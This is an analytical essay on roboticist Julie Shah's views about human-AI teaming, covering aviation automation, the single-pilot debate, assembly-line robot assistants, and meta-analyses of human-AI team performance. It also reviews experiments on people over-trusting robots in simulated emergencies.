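# Julie Shah's public views on human-AI teaming, automation and the future of work

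## Aviation and the origin of Shah's view of automation

Julie Shah is a roboticist and professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who builds robots and software that work alongside people. She argues that artificial intelligence (AI) should make people more capable instead of replacing them, an argument that started with aircraft. She has made this case in interviews and talks, in the 2020 book *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots*, written with the engineer Laura Major, and in business writing with Ben Armstrong, the executive director of MIT's Industrial Performance Center.

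Shah earned a bachelor's (2004) and a master's (2006) in aeronautical and astronautical engineering and a doctorate in autonomous systems (2011), all at MIT, according to Gallagher's *Julie Shah named head of the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics* (2024). She then worked at Boeing on robots for aircraft manufacturing, according to CRA's short biography, *Julie Shah*. She joined the MIT faculty in 2011 and directs its Interactive Robotics Group. She became head of her department on May 1, 2024, and its strategic plan, *To Look Ahead, Look Up* (MIT AeroAstro, 2026), still lists her in that post. One of the plan's priorities is human-AI teaming, which means designing systems in which people and machines share a task and each can anticipate and adjust to the other.

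She is also Chief Robotics Officer at Lila Sciences, according to the company's *Julie Shah, PhD*. *MIT Technology Review* (2025), a notice from MIT's materials science department (DMSE), describes Lila as a startup that uses AI-directed laboratories to plan, run and analyze experiments. So she has a commercial interest in automation as well as an academic one.

### The autopilot and the pilot

An autopilot holds an aircraft at a chosen altitude by repeatedly measuring the altitude, comparing it with the target, and moving the control surfaces to shrink the difference. This is automation, in which a machine does a task that a person did or could do. It can also be augmentation, in which a machine raises what a person can do instead of removing the person. A pilot who no longer has to make constant small corrections has more attention for weather, fuel and traffic. The same system can be both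 because automation describes what happens to the task, while augmentation describes what happens to the person.

Supervisory control means giving an automated system its goals and overseeing it instead of operating it by hand, as a pilot does by setting the altitude and heading and then watching the instruments. The pilot remains a human in the loop as long as they can monitor the autopilot, correct it, or switch it off and fly. Among these arrangements, Shah says she prefers augmentation. In MIT's *Building Human Capacity through Collaborative Robotics*, she describes her laboratory's aim as AI that will "enhance rather than replace human capabilities."

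Shah explained where the preference came from in MINDWORKS's *Human-Robot Collaboration with Julie Shah and Laura Majors*, an undated podcast interview from around the time the book came out. (The transcript adds an "s" to Major's name.) As an undergraduate, she was drawn to control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots, because she liked the problem of making a system "independently capable." Her master's research in human factors engineering, the study of how people perceive, decide and err when they use machines, changed her idea of autopilots. Such a system is "never really truly independently capable," she said, because it has to fit the pilot "like a puzzle piece." Her doctoral work moved from steadying a vehicle to planning and scheduling whole tasks, but the machine's abilities still had to match a person's ability to monitor it, coach it through steps and catch its mistakes.

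Shah's view combines a description with advice. The description is that people choose the destination, maintain the equipment and deal with failures. This is hard to dispute, but it rules out very little, because it is just as true of a drone with nobody aboard. The advice is in her statement that "You never truly want to make something that operates independently." This rules out more and needs more of an argument, since a machine that needed no watching would spare people a lot of tedious work. Her reason was that every system operates within a larger context of teams and organizations. That is a good reason to fit a machine to its surroundings, but a weaker one for keeping a person beside it in every case.

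Shah also drew on aviation when discussing surgical robots, which a surgeon steers from a short distance away in the operating room. She compared them with what happened "when we put a computer between the pilot and the aircraft." Engineers could then design inherently unstable aircraft that burn less fuel but that no person could fly unaided.

A conventional aircraft carries its weight slightly forward, so when a gust pitches the nose up, the extra lift acts behind the center of gravity and pushes the nose back down. In level flight, though, the tail usually has to press down to keep the nose from dropping, so the wing must produce extra lift to offset that push, which adds drag. If designers move the weight back, the tail can stop pressing down and the drag falls. But then a gust that raises the nose creates a force that raises it further, and the deviation can grow faster than a person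 can reliably correct it. A flight computer senses the motion many times a second and moves the control surfaces before the error gets large. The pilot uses the stick to request a motion, and the computer calculates how to produce it. The F-16 fighter is a well-known example.

This is augmentation in the strictest sense, because the pilot and computer together fly something that the pilot alone could not. It also complicates the advice to keep a human in the loop, because whether a person should be able to take over depends on the level of control. The pilot of an unstable aircraft decides where it goes but cannot fly it if every flight computer fails, so protection against computer failure has to come from backup computers.

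### Major's lessons from aviation

Major, then chief technology officer of the driverless-car company Motional, supplied most of the aviation history in the MINDWORKS interview. She recalled finding a paper from the Apollo years on how to divide control between the guidance computer and the astronauts. Her main theme was that aviation added automation in layers over decades, and that people are wrong to think of autonomy as all or nothing.

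Her example was the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which queries nearby aircraft by radio, estimates whether their paths will meet, and recommends an escape maneuver. When both aircraft carry it, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Air traffic controllers and the pilots are also watching the same aircraft. In the same interview, Shah described this principle as the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up.

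Layers can also conflict, and an added layer protects people only if everyone knows which instruction to follow. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, TCAS advised one crew to climb while a controller told it to descend. The crew followed the controller and collided with another aircraft that was descending on its own TCAS advice, killing 71 people.

Major also praised aviation for collecting reports of near misses, many from the people involved, and using them to improve automation and procedures. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so an industry that records them can learn before anyone dies. She wanted robots on streets and sidewalks to be improved the same way, by fielding machines that are safe but sometimes have to stop and call a remote operator, and learning from each stop.

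Major's remaining lesson was that each new generation of cockpit technology brought a spike in accidents and then a steep fall. She named the glass cockpit, which replaced dials with screens, and the flight management system, a computer that stores and follows the route. She gave no figures. The early history of the Airbus A320, the first airliner with fully digital flight controls, fits her account. It entered service in 1988 and had three fatal crashes by January 1992, at Habsheim, Bangalore and Strasbourg, but later built a good safety record. However, three crashes in a small new fleet are too few to establish a rate, and crews who are new to an aircraft may make more mistakes in it whatever the cockpit looks like. Testing the claim would require comparing accidents per flight, year by year, for each cockpit generation, and separating the effects of new equipment from those of inexperienced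 users. Major's account and one aircraft's history make the pattern plausible but do not prove it. She called the early rise "a little bit inevitable," which seems too generous to the designers if better testing and training could prevent some of it.

### Watching for rare failures

Keeping a person in the loop helps only if the person notices when to act. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, argued at a 2026 aviation conference that people are badly suited to this. "Human operators are poor monitors," she said, in the account by Aerospace America (2026), and she pointed out that a National Research Council report had covered the problem in 1951. Most autonomous systems cannot recognize their own limits and call for help. The supervisor therefore has to sit and wait for a rare failure, spot it with incomplete information, and recover the aircraft with flying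 skills that have faded from lack of use. (Experiments on misplaced trust in robots, which Shah cites, add to the worry.)

US rules make the arrangement worse for the pilot, because the pilot in command is responsible for the outcome of the flight however much automation is running. Pritchett said that a human can delegate authority to a machine and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility.

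She did not conclude that pilots should be removed. Technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, she said, and pilots usually deal with them without trouble. In just over half of accidents, the crew cannot resolve a technical failure, but accident statistics leave out the flights on which the crew could. This is a fair objection to judging pilots only by accidents attributed to "pilot error". However, the 20% figure does not show how many of those malfunctions were dangerous or how many an automated system could have handled, and both numbers are needed to judge the value of having a pilot.

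Pritchett's remedy is to give the machine more of a crew member's duties. It should announce what it is doing and why, ask for help as it nears its limits, adapt when goals change, and explain itself in terms a busy pilot can understand. Automation could take over routine radio calls and broad system checks, while pilots fly enough to stay engaged and in practice.

Shah's position is close to this, and not entirely by coincidence, since Major studied under Pritchett at Georgia Tech and did research in her laboratory. Shah too wants machines that behave like good teammates, and in the MINDWORKS interview she defined a good teammate as one who anticipates what others need to know and offers it before they ask. The two differ on the job left to the person. Shah spoke of designing a system to fit a person's ability to monitor it and catch its errors, but Pritchett argues that this ability is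 poor. Under the puzzle piece comparison, the machine must fit people's limits too, so the designer should ask them to do less monitoring. Shah's principle allows for that conclusion, but Pritchett drew it and turned it into requirements that an engineer could check. Her "shared responsibility" still covers only duties, and the law holds the pilot to account when the machine fails to ask for help.

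### How many pilots

The dispute over whether an airliner needs two pilots throughout a flight is the practical test of these ideas. European rules require two on commercial flights by any jet and by any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Travel Tomorrow reported that Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 to relax this requirement. Both pilots would be in place for takeoff and landing, but during cruise one could rest while the other flew alone. Airbus presented the idea as a way for crews to organize their time in the cockpit better. But *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study for EASA, describes the aim as reducing the number of pilots that long-haul flights require. Airlines now put extra pilots on the longest flights so that crew members can take turns to sleep.

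The study drew on experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. One pilot would be alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a stretch, whereas European guidance now limits short rests in the cockpit to 45 minutes. When something cut the solo stretch short, crews reported difficulty working as a crew again, partly because the resting pilot had just woken and partly because that pilot had gone so long without following the flight. The experimenters measured no effect of grogginess on performance, although earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. Most participants also struggled to keep to the recovery period set for the waking pilot. Rutten and colleagues acknowledge that the crews had no set procedure for briefing each other after an interruption, that few pilots took part in the sleep experiment, and that the manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems meant to help.

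EASA concluded that, with today's cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated," but it has not quantified any added danger. Its concerns included fatigue, grogginess on waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, detecting a pilot's incapacitation, and toilet breaks. It wants the benefit of new cockpit technology demonstrated with two pilots aboard first. Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expected advanced projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly to stay at the research stage for some years.

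In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew exemptions that let one trained pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, which are much smaller than airliners but built for two pilots. Godlewski (2026) reported in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* that the agency cited "widespread noncompliance" with the training conditions. The change took effect on September 29, according to Htin (2026) in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*. According to an automated summary attached to Godlewski's article, single-pilot Citations have twice the accident rate of two-pilot ones. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't separate the effect of flying with one pilot from that of poor training. These aircraft also lack the new systems that Airbus and Dassault propose, so the figure is weak evidence about single-pilot cruise in a future airliner.

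The pilots' unions oppose any reduction in the number of pilots. Ambrosi (2024) writes in *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you* as president of the Air Line Pilots Association, which represents more than 78,000 pilots. He accuses manufacturers of pursuing profit, and cites a FedEx crew that avoided a collision in fog at Austin in 2023 and an Alaska Airlines crew that landed safely after a door plug blew out in 2024. Both incidents are good evidence for having two pilots, but the FedEx aircraft was about to land and the Alaska aircraft was still climbing, and the cruise proposal keeps two pilots at the controls in those phases. The incidents are better evidence against having a single pilot for the whole flight than against the cruise proposal.

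The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the campaign in December 2026. Its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes the federation's civil aviation chair, Sara Nelson, as saying "one pilot means no backup." The federation is also open about the jobs at stake, and its *Safety Starts With 2* calls reduced crewing the leading edge of "automation-driven de-staffing."

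Companies that sell autonomy also have an interest in the debate, on the opposite side from the unions. Burns (2026), the technology chief of a firm that develops autonomous pilot systems, describes autonomy in *Merlin CTO* as a new crew member that takes on part of the workload while human pilots stay in the cockpit. The unions say they welcome AI that supports a two-pilot crew, so both sides talk about augmentation much as Shah does. Burns does not say how many pilots an airliner would still need, and the puzzle-piece principle does not determine the number either, because an engineer could follow it when designing a cockpit for one pilot or two.

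## Robots and software as assistants: the case Shah made up to 2019

Shah's preference for machines that fit people came from aviation, and in 2019 she gave a reason to expect that someone would build them. In *Augmentation*, the transcript of an audio program from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Chiarenza interviewed her, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and several other researchers about AI at work. Shah said she did not see "any sort of predetermined path" for the technology. She argued that roboticists who try to replace people will probably make progress at it, but that they will develop a different technology if they instead measure their work by productivity, safety or ergonomics (how well a job suits the worker's body).

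This is convincing as an account of research. Two laboratories that start with the same robot arm will end up with different machines if they measure different things. If one counts the tasks the arm can finish with nobody present, its engineers will spend years on grasping cables and clips. Engineers at the other will spend those years predicting what a worker will reach for next if their measure is the seconds the worker loses or the strain on the worker's back.

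But Shah's measures do not favor the worker by themselves. Productivity usually means output per hour of labor, and a company can raise it by removing workers. Removing all of them would also eliminate injuries and back problems. The measures lead to assistants only if the designer has already decided to keep the worker, which is the decision in dispute.

### Fetching parts on the assembly line

One of Shah's two examples came from car factories. Robots did only about half the work of building a car, she said, and people still did the final assembly, installing cabling, seats and other parts that call for dexterity. Her laboratory developed a robot to assist with that work instead of trying to automate it. Like a surgical assistant, the robot brought a few workers the right part for the dashboard at the right time. This saved each worker the walk to and from a parts cart, and on a line where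 every second matters, the savings added up to a business case.

Then a worker on the line raised a problem. The company rotated people through jobs because repeating one motion all day is bad for the body, and walking to the cart had been part of the variety. The robot eliminated that walk, which was wasted time for production but useful for the worker. Shah concluded that the company would also have to redesign the job, by changing how it rotated people or distributed the work.

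The story supports her view that engineers need workers' knowledge and also shows that her measures can conflict. A laboratory that measured only time would have called the robot a success. Ankit Shah, then her doctoral student, made a related point in *Automation* (2019) with the example of a robot that installs a car's wiring. The company may have to redesign the cables so the robot can grip them, and pass whatever the robot cannot install to the next station. It also has to find out everything the previous workers did and reassign those duties, or errors and delays will follow.

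### Swapping roles with a robot

A robot that hands over parts has to predict what its partner will do, and people do the same job in different ways. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (2013), Nikolaidis and Shah borrowed a method from human teams, whose members learn each other's jobs by trading places. They recruited 36 people at MIT for a simple task in which the person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Some people liked to place all the screws first, while others wanted each one drilled before they placed the next. The experimenters asked for each person's preference and deliberately started the robot with a different plan.

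The robot's plan was a Markov decision process, a model of a task as a set of states and actions. Training could change the plan's transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) was the chance that the workbench would go from state s to state s′ after the robot took action a, which depended on what the person did next. The reward R(s, a) was the value of the robot taking action a in state s. In a normal round, the person placed screws, the robot drilled, and the software updated T by counting the person's choices. Then the two swapped roles in a virtual workshop. The person drilled, and the software added a fixed amount to R(s, a) for each drilling action the person chose. It then recalculated the plan that would earn the most reward, given how the person was likely to behave.

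The comparison group never swapped roles, so its members placed screws in every round. They also rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, a standard way to train a robot by reinforcement learning. Afterwards everyone did the task with a real robot arm.

The robot's plan matched 96% of the drilling actions that people wanted in the group that swapped, against 75% in the group that gave marks. People who had swapped also rated their trust in the robot to do the right thing at the right time at 3.84 out of 5, compared with 2.82. To measure how smoothly the pairs worked, Nikolaidis and Shah looked only at the 20 participants who wanted to place one screw while the robot drilled another. Person and robot moved at the same time for 5.44 seconds in the first group and 3.18 in the second, a gain of 71%. The paper also reports that people who swapped spent 41% less time idle, but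 its own averages, 7.19 seconds against 10.17, give a reduction of 29%. (The 41% is how much longer the comparison group waited.)

The benefit may have come from demonstration rather than from swapping roles. A person who does the drilling shows the robot the right action, while a person who marks an action as bad only rules one out. A third group that demonstrated the drilling without swapping roles would have helped separate the two explanations. Nikolaidis and Shah also left completion time for later work, and they compared two ways of training a team. The experiment therefore supports training people and robots together, but it cannot show whether the team was better than a person working alone.

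### Advice on the labor ward

Shah's other example was the nurse manager of a labor and delivery floor, who assigns patients to rooms and nurses to patients and controls parts of the operating room schedule. Shah compared the job to an air traffic controller's and said it was computationally harder, though nurse managers did it without decision-support software and learned it over years of apprenticeship. Her laboratory wanted software that could learn from experts' decisions and help train novices faster.

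She argued against having such software make the decisions itself. Many of them are ambiguous, she said, and depend on judgment, personal relationships and things that people learn by talking to each other. They require more knowledge than engineers could encode in a machine "today or even capture in real time." She proposed that the software start by offering suggestions on the easiest decisions, which would leave the nurse more attention for the hard ones, much as an autopilot does for a pilot.

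Advice helps only if people can tell when it is bad. In *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care*, Neel Shah, Golen and colleagues (2016), including Julie Shah and Matthew Gombolay, tested whether nurses and doctors could. Their software learned by comparing each action an expert took with the other actions available at that moment. Participants received good and bad recommendations from both a robot and a computer, and they accepted the good ones 90% of the time. The experimenters had worried that a robot's physical presence would make people too trusting, but participants accepted bad advice and rejected good advice about as often with the robot as with the computer. They adjusted somewhat better with the robot when the quality of the advice changed.

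These results are encouraging about trust, but they do not show whether patients would do better, because the experiment measured what nurses and doctors accepted, not what happened on a ward afterwards.

### Whether teams beat the better partner

The Boston Fed's editors made a stronger claim for augmentation than Shah did in the interview. Chiarenza (2019), in *Recommendations*, wrote that in many situations it can create a team that works better than "either machine or human could do alone," and the Boston Fed's *Introduction* to the same issue says that well-planned teams are more productive than either partner separately. Ankit Shah described this as the common thread of the laboratory's research. Julie Shah spoke of enhancing what people can do, which is a weaker claim because a team can outperform a person working alone and still do worse than the machine alone.

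Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested both claims by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but scored 0.23 below whichever partner did better alone.

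How well the team did depended mostly on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the team fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

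In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the team's score depended on how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. The hotel reviews show how hard that is. If the person and the AI make errors independently, and the person reconsiders only when they disagree, both are right on 0.73 × 0.55, or about 40%, of the reviews, and they disagree on about 48%. Each review is either fake or genuine, so one of them is right in every disagreement, and about seven times in ten it is the AI. A person who always accepted the AI's answer would therefore score 73%. To do better, the person has to choose correctly in more than seven out of ten disagreements, and the actual team score implies that people did so in about six.

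*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) states the general condition that at least one partner must be able to identify and correct the other's errors. It also describes a "dominance trap," in which a much stronger AI erodes people's willingness or ability to correct it. Teams may therefore lose their advantage as AI improves.

Better AI has not solved the problem so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 but worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself, and it falls to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents did almost all of the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers' checks were small.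 Still, the new result agrees with the earlier one, even though the two sets of studies are almost entirely different.

This largely doesn't count against Shah's parts-fetching robot, which took over the fetching and left the worker to install the dashboard without its advice. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance like this, too few to settle anything. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better than other teams when compared with both people alone and the better partner. This correlation favors the design Shah chose for the factory, though experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

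The experiments apply more directly to the ward software, because a nurse who accepts or rejects its suggestions is in the same position as most of the people tested. By Shah's account, expert nurses were better than the software in 2019, and teams in the experiments gained when the person was better than the AI. If the software became better than the nurses, the two together could make worse decisions than the software alone. There would still be a case for keeping the nurse. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth having even if average accuracy falls, although Pritchett's warning about human monitors applies to nurses too.

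Practice may also matter more than these averages suggest. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study gave people one session, about 30 decisions and no feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. Where people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31. With both, they did better by 0.30, but the range of uncertainty includes zero and no study had deliberately varied feedback. Nurses work with the same colleagues and tools for years, so a single session represents their job poorly. But feedback on a ward is often slow or unclear, and a nurse may never learn whether a different room assignment would have been better.

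### Limits that have moved

Some of what Shah said in 2019 depended on the limits of machines at the time. She said robots were still a long way from doing much of final assembly. Carmakers are now trying humanoid robots on factory work. Leggett (2026), in *Volvo Cars trains Hexagon Robotics' humanoids for manufacturing*, reports that Volvo has brought humanoids to its plant in Ghent. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's robots succeed 98% of the time at a station for fitting nuts, one percentage point behind people, and 90% of the time at sorting console covers and folding bins. On a line that makes a car a minute, a 2% failure rate at one station still means more than one failure an hour.

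BMW's humanoid in Spartanburg, South Carolina, takes parts from bins, puts them in a cart and pulls the cart across the floor, according to 新华报业网's *全球车企竞相拥抱人形机器人 大规模应用仍存现实瓶颈* (2026), a Chinese report on carmakers' plans. This is close to the job Shah gave her assistant. A BMW logistics executive said the robots were still slower than people but improving fast. Ben Armstrong, Shah's later co-author, said in the same report that basic tasks such as sorting parts can usually be automated in simpler and cheaper ways. So dexterity is still a limit, though a weaker one than in 2019, and cost is now also a reason not to use these robots.

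Her reason for keeping the nurse manager in charge holds up less well today. In 2019 engineers had to encode an expert's knowledge. Language models can now work directly from speech and text and apply loosely worded criteria. The agents in *AutoAnalysis* screened 15,495 records and then judged full papers against written rules, work that would have needed trained researchers in 2019. Ward decisions also depend on what a nurse notices in a corridor or hears from a worried colleague, and a model can't use that information unless someone records it. This limit comes from the information the model receives, so a hospital could reduce it by recording more.

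Her other reasons would hold even if robots were more capable. The worker who spotted the ergonomics problem knew something about the job that the engineers had missed, and a more dexterous robot would have caused the same problem. People would also still have a claim to safe and decent work if robots could do all the work.

### Who makes the choice

Acemoglu's remarks in the same program suggest the objection that researchers can choose what to invent, but employers choose what to buy and how to use it. He said that new tasks for people had kept better pace with automation in the four decades after the Second World War than they did by 2019. He reasoned that either inventors had run out of ideas for technologies that complement workers or the incentives had changed. He favored the second explanation because he saw many ways AI could complement workers, and he named three possible causes: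 government support for innovation, what businesses gain from automating instead of employing people, and the priorities of the companies that lead the field.

His own example shows how much depends on those incentives. AI could identify where each pupil is struggling and suggest another way to teach the topic, and he thought schools would then need "five times as many teachers" to provide that individual attention. But a school short of money might use the same software to teach with fewer teachers.

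A company that owns the parts-fetching robot faces a similar decision. If ten workers each spend a tenth of their shift walking, a robot that removes the walking frees the hours of one full-time worker. The company can use those hours to build more cars, ease the pace, or cut a job, and the robot's design doesn't determine which.

Shah did not answer Acemoglu directly, but she ended by saying that augmentation is a choice for policymakers and individual companies as well as researchers. That makes her argument more realistic but also weaker, because researchers who want augmentation now depend on two other groups wanting it too. Her later experience supports this. She told MIT in an interview that workplaces had put few robots to the uses her group expected, even though the technology had improved. She concluded that workplaces need systems that are more flexible and easier to use. That may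 be right, but a company can also understand an assistant well and decide that it is not worth the money.

Assistants need more programming and maintenance than ordinary industrial robots, so without help a small firm may find it cheaper to replace workers even where an assistant would be more useful. Chiarenza's *Recommendations* proposes to change this with business incentives and research money that is not tied to large technology companies. Shah herself proposed making the technology flexible enough for factory workers to adapt it themselves, since researchers cannot study every job in person. This would let workers' knowledge shape how the machine is used, as happened by luck with the walking, but it would not give them a say in how many workers the company keeps.

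## Over-trust and brittle robots: the warnings of 2020 and 2021

In *What To Expect When You're Expecting Robots*, Laura Major and Shah (2020) argued that robots would soon work in busy public places, where their value would depend on how well they behaved around people. The book is mainly concerned with people on the sidewalk, whom Major calls bystanders. Unlike the nurses and assembly workers who used Shah's machines, bystanders have no chance to get to know the robots. They may not know where a robot is going, what it can see, or even whether a car has a driver.

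Shah said the book gave equal weight to changing robots and changing their surroundings. MIT News' *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots* (2020) gives the example of a delivery robot that meets someone pushing a stroller and balancing a cup of coffee. A considerate pedestrian would step aside, and Shah believed a robot could learn to read the same cues. For cities, she and Major proposed robot lanes similar to bike lanes, and a common sensor that would let robots from different manufacturers detect each other, as aircraft do. People could also carry transmitters, such as a crossing guard's baton that could make every nearby robot pause while children crossed.

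Thomas Arnold, who studies robot ethics at Tufts University, explains the rationale these proposals share in AI and Faith's *Review of “What to Expect When You’re Expecting Robots”*. If a city makes its streets more predictable, a robot can manage with less common sense. Major and Shah rank places by "societal entropy", or how often something unexpected happens there. On a clear road, a driver needs to know little more than the speed limit, but if a branch has fallen, the driver has to guess what other drivers will do and whether a child is about to run out and pick it up.

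But someone has to give up the space or carry the transmitter. Arnold wanted more about disability, citing a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that blocked a crosswalk and left a wheelchair user stranded in the road. San Francisco had a similar problem in 2017, when delivery robots crowded its sidewalks, and it strictly limited their number. That was the simplest way to make the sidewalks more predictable, though MIT News suggests it may have come at the expense of innovation.

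### Drivers in lakes

Over-trust means relying on a machine more than its abilities justify, while calibrated trust matches what the machine can and cannot do. Shah illustrated the difference with GPS in an August 2020 interview with Publishers Weekly. Some drivers had followed their GPS into lakes and rivers. The better the system worked overall, she said, "the easier it is to follow the directions when you shouldn't."

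A driver who gets a bad direction every week keeps looking at the road. But if only one direction in 10,000 is dangerous and the driver follows 20 a day, dangerous directions will be 500 days apart on average, and checking will seem like wasted effort on the days between. The number of accidents depends on how often the machine errs and how often the person misses the error. If a better system makes a tenth as many errors, but drivers miss 50% of them instead of 5%, there will be just as many accidents. Real improvements need not cancel out like this, but counting only the machine's errors can exaggerate the benefit.

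Shah thought that over about ten years people had become better at judging when to trust GPS, and that accidents caused by trusting it too much had become rarer. She gave no figures, and better maps would also have reduced these accidents, even if drivers never learned to check the directions.

### The robot in the smoke

Her evidence about robots was an evacuation experiment at Georgia Tech. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) sets out the experimenters' formal account of trust in full. It defines trust as a person's belief that another agent will act to reduce a risk the person has taken. In the simplest case, the risk is R = L × p, where L is what the person loses if the agent fails and p is the probability that it will. The person relies on the agent if R is low enough for them to tolerate. Seeing a robot get lost should raise p, so fewer people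 should follow it afterwards. This happened in online simulations, where a single failure by the robot guide halved people's willingness to follow it through a computer maze presented as an emergency.

Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, then tried it with a real robot. They recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, and did not tell them to expect an emergency. A hidden researcher steered a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. It took some straight there, but with others it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer read an article behind a closed door, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door,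 the robot was pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although exit signs marked the way they had come in.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 30 people started, but two never left the room and the researchers excluded two more. Thirteen is a small sample. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it get lost, a sample that size would include no refusers about one time in 18.

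The follow-up groups were smaller still. Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, lists five people who had an immobilized robot and six who received wrong guidance during the emergency. The total of 42 leaves five for a third group, whose robot had apparently broken down. For the group of six, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them did not leave by the safe way they had come in. Wagner and colleagues report that 27 of the 29 people who saw the robot fail in some way followed it or stood by it. That figure combines the two responses, though standing beside a robot is a much milder mistake than walking into a dark room.

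Shah combined these experiments when she described them in the MINDWORKS interview. She correctly said that half the participants had seen the robot malfunction and followed it anyway. But she added that they followed it wherever it went, "including when the robot led them to a dark closet with clearly no exit." The dark room was part of the follow-up with six people. The robot pointed to it instead of leading anyone in, and some of the six, but not all, followed its directions. Errors during the emergency were the only thing the researchers found that stopped people from following the robot, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*. So the experiment supports her point that people ignore a robot's earlier failures better than her point that they ignore obvious danger.

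It is also unclear how much of this was trust. Many participants never noticed the exit sign, and some said they had not felt in danger or had treated the smoke as part of the experiment. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that people who saw no alternative were not making a decision about trust as they define it. The experiment did not compare the robot with a human guide or an ordinary sign pointing the same way, so it cannot show that people trust robots in particular too much.

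Following a guide to an unfamiliar exit can also be sensible. Wagner points out in the slides that people tend to leave by the door they came in through, and that crowding there can kill, as in the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which left 100 dead. In a later experiment with 112 people, about 95% followed a robot to a more distant and less familiar exit, according to *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023). But following a robot is over-trust only when the robot is wrong or has given good reason for doubt. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner cautions that laboratory results may not predict what people do in a real emergency.

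Better evidence comes from a study that Wagner and colleagues describe, in which a robot outside a locked dormitory asked passersby to let it in. The passersby did not know they were in an experiment, and there was no emergency. Fifteen people thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them still let it in. They had noticed the risk and had an obvious alternative, although politeness could explain some of their behavior.

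The 2016 paper concludes that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning." A robot could report a broken wheel, but a GPS unit whose map shows a road where there is a lake could not report the mistake, because it has no way to detect it. People therefore need to know in advance which kinds of error a machine cannot detect.

### Bodies, practice and feedback

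Shah also claimed that people can trust a machine with a body, especially a humanlike one, more than its abilities justify. Publishers Weekly's 2020 piece on *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots* quotes a stronger version from the book, that the more a machine resembles a human, the more people rely on it inappropriately.

The evidence is better for physical presence than for resemblance. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction by video from another room. But obeying an odd request is different from misjudging what a machine can do. On the labor ward, nurses and doctors accepted bad advice from a computer about as often as from a robot. The Georgia Tech experiment cannot settle the question because every participant saw much the same robot.

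Humanlike behavior in robots can also make people wary. Shah recalled a study in which people took a long detour around a robot if its camera head turned to follow them as they passed. On a car assembly line, she said, half a second can decide whether a robot is worth buying, so a friendly-looking head that delays each passerby by a second or two could make the robot a bad investment. She advised making every such design decision deliberately, with an understanding of its effects. This advice is easier to defend than a general rule that resemblance to humans causes over-trust.

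More recent research on software suggests that people still misjudge how much to rely on it. But the shortfall of human-AI teams in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues does not show that over-trust was the main problem, because trusting the AI too little could also have caused it. The review by Berger and colleagues found a tentative benefit from feedback, which fits the GPS example, since a driver who reaches the edge of a lake gets clear feedback that the GPS was wrong.

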